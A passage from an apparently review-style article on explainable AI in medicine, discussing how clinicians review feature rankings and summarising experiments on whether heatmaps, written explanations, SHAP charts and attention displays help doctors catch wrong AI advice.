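In the asthma case, developers could have reported that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death, but they needed doctors to explain that intensive care was the reason. Whether the prediction is acceptable also depends on the model's purpose. It might be acceptable for estimating how many deaths to expect under current care but dangerous for choosing whom to send home.

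Developers can make the review more informative by asking clinicians to write down, before they see the ranking, which features they expect to matter and whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Clinicians then find it harder to invent a reason for every listed feature afterwards. Developers can also mix in rankings from models trained on shuffled outcomes, without saying which is which. If clinicians approve these as readily as the real ranking, their approval is no evidence that the model has learned anything about the disease.

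When clinicians object to a feature, developers should first check whether a different scoring method and retrained models also rank it highly. If so, they should then examine how the hospital collected the data and treated the patients. A feature that passes these checks may be a real discovery, but it needs confirmation in new patients before anyone uses it to guide care.

For individual patients, clinicians should mainly check the inputs. They can see whether a laboratory value is out of date or belongs to someone else, and whether the inputs omit something important, such as a treatment that began an hour ago. These checks can justify overriding a prediction even when the displayed feature ranking imperfectly describes how the model produced it.

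## Whether clinicians can tell a good explanation from a bad one

An explanation helps clinicians catch a model's errors only if it makes wrong advice less convincing than right advice. An explanation that makes all advice more convincing will still raise clinicians' average accuracy when the model is usually right. Researchers therefore have to report clinicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

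### Skin diagnosis with and without explanations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied 153 primary care doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each doctor looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI's advice was right for about 79% of the photographs. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

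Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without an explanation. But the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. With only about 38 doctors for each kind of explanation, the study could not have detected a moderate effect.

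Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but the difficulty of the task may also explain it. Without help, the doctors were wrong nine times out of ten, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. They also made limited use of right advice, and doctors who disregard much of the advice they receive will look resilient when it is wrong. When shown the prediction without an explanation, their accuracy was roughly 37%, although copying the AI would have given them about 79%.

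Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning that they were wrong in every case in which the AI was wrong. This definition also includes doctors who ignore the AI and reach a different wrong diagnosis. Someone with an unaided accuracy of 11.5% who ignored all advice would have a 78% chance of being classed as deferential if the AI was wrong in two cases, and a 69% chance if it was wrong in three. The measure therefore partly reflects diagnostic skill, which may also be why deferential participants did worse before they saw any advice.

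Half of the doctors made their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, and the other half saw the advice first. Seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential doctors most, by 19 points, when the advice came with text. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that doctors' ability to catch errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because 19 points is three or four doctors in groups of about 19. Xu and colleagues also report worse outcomes with advice first when the AI was wrong, but overall final accuracy was about the same in either order. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first is still an easy precaution.

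One clear benefit of the written explanations was that doctors' confidence was more closely related to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI.

In a separate, easier task, 623 people without medical training judged whether a mole was a melanoma. The AI was right for 10 of their 12 images.

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in points | Prediction alone | Heatmap | Similar images | Written explanation |
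|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |

The written explanation produced the largest overall gain in accuracy, 7.7 points, but the lowest accuracy when the AI was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, adding the written explanation would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. An overall gain is therefore not evidence that an explanation helps people notice errors.

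### Heatmaps from a biased model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice an obvious fault in a model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure, using case descriptions and chest X-rays. An AI model rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray the model had used.

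On their own, the clinicians gave the right answer about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained models to be biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

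These heatmaps correctly pointed to the fault by highlighting bones outside the lungs, where low density indicates old age. Clinicians may not have recognised low bone density as a sign of age, or may have assumed that the heatmap was slightly off. Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Technical tests of faithfulness would not have revealed this problem, because it lay in how clinicians interpreted the heatmaps.

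Another experiment compared two ways of explaining advice on chest X-rays. In it, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight X-rays. The advice was correct for six of them and wrong for two. One group saw a box around the relevant area, and the other saw a typical example of the suggested disease.

| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
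| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The experiment chose at random which X-rays came with wrong advice, so harder X-rays cannot explain the fall from about 90% to 25%. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice more readily and after less thought than those who saw examples, whether or not it was right. This helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference between the groups was small and could be due to chance, since each physician received wrong advice only twice. Radiologists had prepared the boxes and examples by hand, and the experiment had no group without explanations. It therefore shows that the format of an explanation affects how quickly doctors agree, but not whether either format is better than no explanation.

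### Four combinations of advice and explanation

An explanation can describe a patient accurately even when the advice is wrong, or inaccurately when it is right. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, therefore measured the correctness of advice and explanations separately. Three radiologists judged whether an AI's advice on each of 80 chest X-rays was right, and rated from 1 to 7 how much of the explanation was clinically correct. The researchers then split the explanations at the median rating, which gave four combinations of right or wrong advice with a higher- or lower-rated explanation. The last column of the table adds an equivalent of each combination for a model that warns of sepsis and lists the features behind each warning.

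| Advice | Explanation | Kayser and colleagues' term | Equivalent for a sepsis warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Less correct | Revealing | A false alarm lists a lactate value that belongs to another patient |
| Wrong | More correct | Misleading | A false alarm lists a high lactate and a fast heart rate, both real but caused by a seizure |
| Right | Less correct | Confusing | A justified alarm lists another patient's lactate value |
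| Right | More correct | Convincing | A justified alarm lists a high lactate and low blood pressure, both caused by sepsis |

The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, they had to say whether the condition that an AI suggested was present. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays without an explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

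Average accuracy across all the X-rays was about the same for the four displays, because gains in some combinations cancelled losses in others. When explanation and advice matched, as in the revealing and convincing combinations, a heatmap with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. When they did not match, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Participants therefore responded to the content of these explanations, which helped or harmed them depending on whether it was a good guide to the advice.

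With text alone, participants in the misleading combination were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation. In the confusing combination, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps. Both results probably occurred because participants tended to agree with written explanations even when these contained errors, and agreeing was correct in the confusing combination.

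Participants nevertheless liked text best. They ranked heatmaps last and thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced all the advice. A hospital that chose the explanations its doctors preferred might therefore get the type most likely to make them accept errors.

The ratings in this experiment measure whether an explanation is true of the patient, not whether it is faithful to the model. The network produced a diagnosis before generating the explanation, so the explanation could describe the X-ray correctly without describing how the network had reached the diagnosis. Explanations were generally less correct when the advice was wrong, which gave participants a useful warning. Developers who adjust explanations until they look medically sound could remove this warning and make the explanations misleading.

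### Experiments with ranked features

The clinical experiment whose explanations were most like the feature rankings in biomedical papers concerned treatment for sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients: the patient's record alone, or the record with the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, with an AI's suggested doses, or with the AI's doses and its top five features.

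The AI's suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose without it. When the suggestion was shown with its top five features, the shift was 85. For the blood pressure drug, the two shifts were equal after rounding. Showing the features therefore had no detectable effect on how much the suggestion changed the doses. The doctors rated the features about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained advice more closely.

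This result may be due as much to how the features were ranked as to the doctors. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The display gave the highest rank to the features on which the patient was closest to the group's average. Such a list indicates why the patient belongs to the group, but not why the AI recommends a particular dose for that group. Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible, and the doctors may have been right to ignore them.

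The experiment also could not test whether the features helped doctors to reject bad advice, because nobody knows the correct dose for these patients. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant choice by Jacobs and colleagues that deliberately included poor recommendations, and explanations did not help clinicians reject them. They also cite an experiment outside medicine in which adding an explanation made advice more influential, but a good explanation had no more effect than a poor one.

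Researchers in the Italian ALFABETO project tested explanations of a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients need to stay in hospital. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports the opinions of ten experienced clinicians on SHAP and two other methods. In a thesis from the project, Orlowska found that clinicians followed the model's advice in 86% of cases, although it was right in only 50%. Even if they followed all the correct advice, they must also have followed at least 72% of the incorrect advice. Orlowska did not compare them with clinicians who saw the same predictions without explanations, so the thesis is evidence that clinicians relied too much on the model, but not that the explanations caused this.

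Reading the charts does not seem to be what clinicians find difficult. Thirty doctors, nurses and other clinicians correctly interpreted SHAP values for an AI sepsis test in 235 of 240 assessments.

Interviews suggest that clinicians often judge a feature ranking by whether it contains what they expected, which tests only its plausibility. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a cardiovascular specialist approved of a SHAP chart topped by NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, saying "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another participant had to ask what a SHAP value was.

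Approval surveys have the same limitation. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a model that detects irregular heartbeats. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses. More trust is an improvement only if clinicians place it in the right predictions, and neither result shows that they did.

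### Attention displays in medical abstracts

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) studied attention weights as an aid to sorting medical research. A transformer predicted each abstract's study type, such as randomised trial or systematic review. Five medical experts each classified 200 abstracts and rated the help they received on a scale of 1 to 5. The screen highlighted words by attention weight, using a coloured background, darker text or a bar under each word, but some abstracts had no highlighting.

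The experts rated the model's predicted probability above 4 on average, but they rated the highlighted words much lower. For systematic reviews, coloured backgrounds scored 2.58 and bars scored 1.75. The model's F1 score was 0.97, so the experts had few errors to find and could do well by accepting its answers.

The experts' ratings depended partly on the design of the display, which has no bearing on faithfulness. Backgrounds and bars displayed the same kind of score but received different ratings. The explanations may have been unfaithful, because the weights came from the final layer, averaged over heads, and scores of this kind did badly in the technical tests described earlier. Carvallo and colleagues did not run a deletion test to check. The low ratings do not show that the experts had recognised an unfaithful explanation, because they could not compare the highlighted words with what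 the model used.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) found something similar for scores like those in a feature ranking. In its experiments, medical students and members of the public said they understood and trusted a simple deletion method more than SHAP. When the researchers accounted for format, the deletion method kept its advantage only when its scores were written as text and the SHAP scores were shown as a chart, so the preference seems to have been more for the text than for the method.

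### Why the results differ

The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and that wrong recommendations consistently and substantially lowered clinicians' performance. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but they sometimes led clinicians to accept wrong advice.

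Part of the variation comes from how well clinicians do the task without help. The doctors in the skin study were wrong so often that bad advice could barely lower their accuracy, but it could do much more harm in Jabbour and colleagues' study, where clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. Agreeing with an AI is also not always overreliance, because a clinician who is less accurate than the model should usually follow it.

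Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, take this into account by defining reliance as appropriate if clinicians use the model's estimate when it is better than their own and disregard it when it is worse. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with earlier scans. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation. Neither the last improvement nor the rise in appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2% was significant.

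Individual clinicians' results varied widely around these averages. One clinician agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate with explanations. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful had generally improved more, which conflicts with Nagendran and colleagues' finding that such ratings are uninformative. But this result comes from only ten people, so it is weak evidence for relying on the ratings.

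Text alone led to the most overreliance in Kayser and colleagues' experiment. This may be because text supplies a reason and can sound convincing whatever the prediction, whereas a heatmap leaves readers to work out why an area is important. Adding a heatmap gave participants something to check the text against, and they were 7.3 points more accurate with both than with text alone when the advice was wrong.

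### From images and text to feature rankings

Wrong advice probably also causes harm when models use laboratory values or genes, because the harm appeared in several tasks and does not depend on a particular kind of explanation. The results on written explanations are relevant wherever a language model turns a ranking into sentences, as in the reports that the 12 cardiologists approved. A sentence such as "the risk is high because lactate is raised" gives the reader a medical reason, even though the score behind it is evidence only that lactate affected the output.

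A list of features might have exposed the bias in Jabbour and colleagues' models more clearly than a heatmap did, because it would have named age instead of highlighting bones. But older people get pneumonia more often, so clinicians might have accepted age as a sensible reason. To recognize the bias, they would have needed to know how strongly the model responded to age. A feature with no medical meaning, such as a hospital scanner's ID number, should be easier to reject.

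In some ways, a bad ranking of features is probably harder to recognise than a bad heatmap. A doctor looking at an X-ray can see when the highlighted area is outside the lung. With a ranked list, the doctor can check that the patient's lactate is 4.1, but not that the model used it. Few clinicians would have firm expectations about most of the genes in a list.

These experiments varied the advice, the format or the clinical correctness of the explanation. None compared a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one for the same prediction, so they do not directly show whether clinicians can recognise an unfaithful ranking. A direct test would give every group of clinicians the same predictions, some of them wrong. One group would see no ranking, another would see a ranking that had passed deletion tests, and a third would see features ranked by their correlation with the outcome, computed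 without using the model. If the second and third groups made equally good decisions, the faithfulness of the ranking would have made no practical difference to them.

Such a test would need many cases with wrong advice. Doctors in the skin study each saw only two or three such cases, while Kayser and colleagues' participants each saw about 24. This is one reason their experiment could distinguish explanations that reveal errors from those that hide them.
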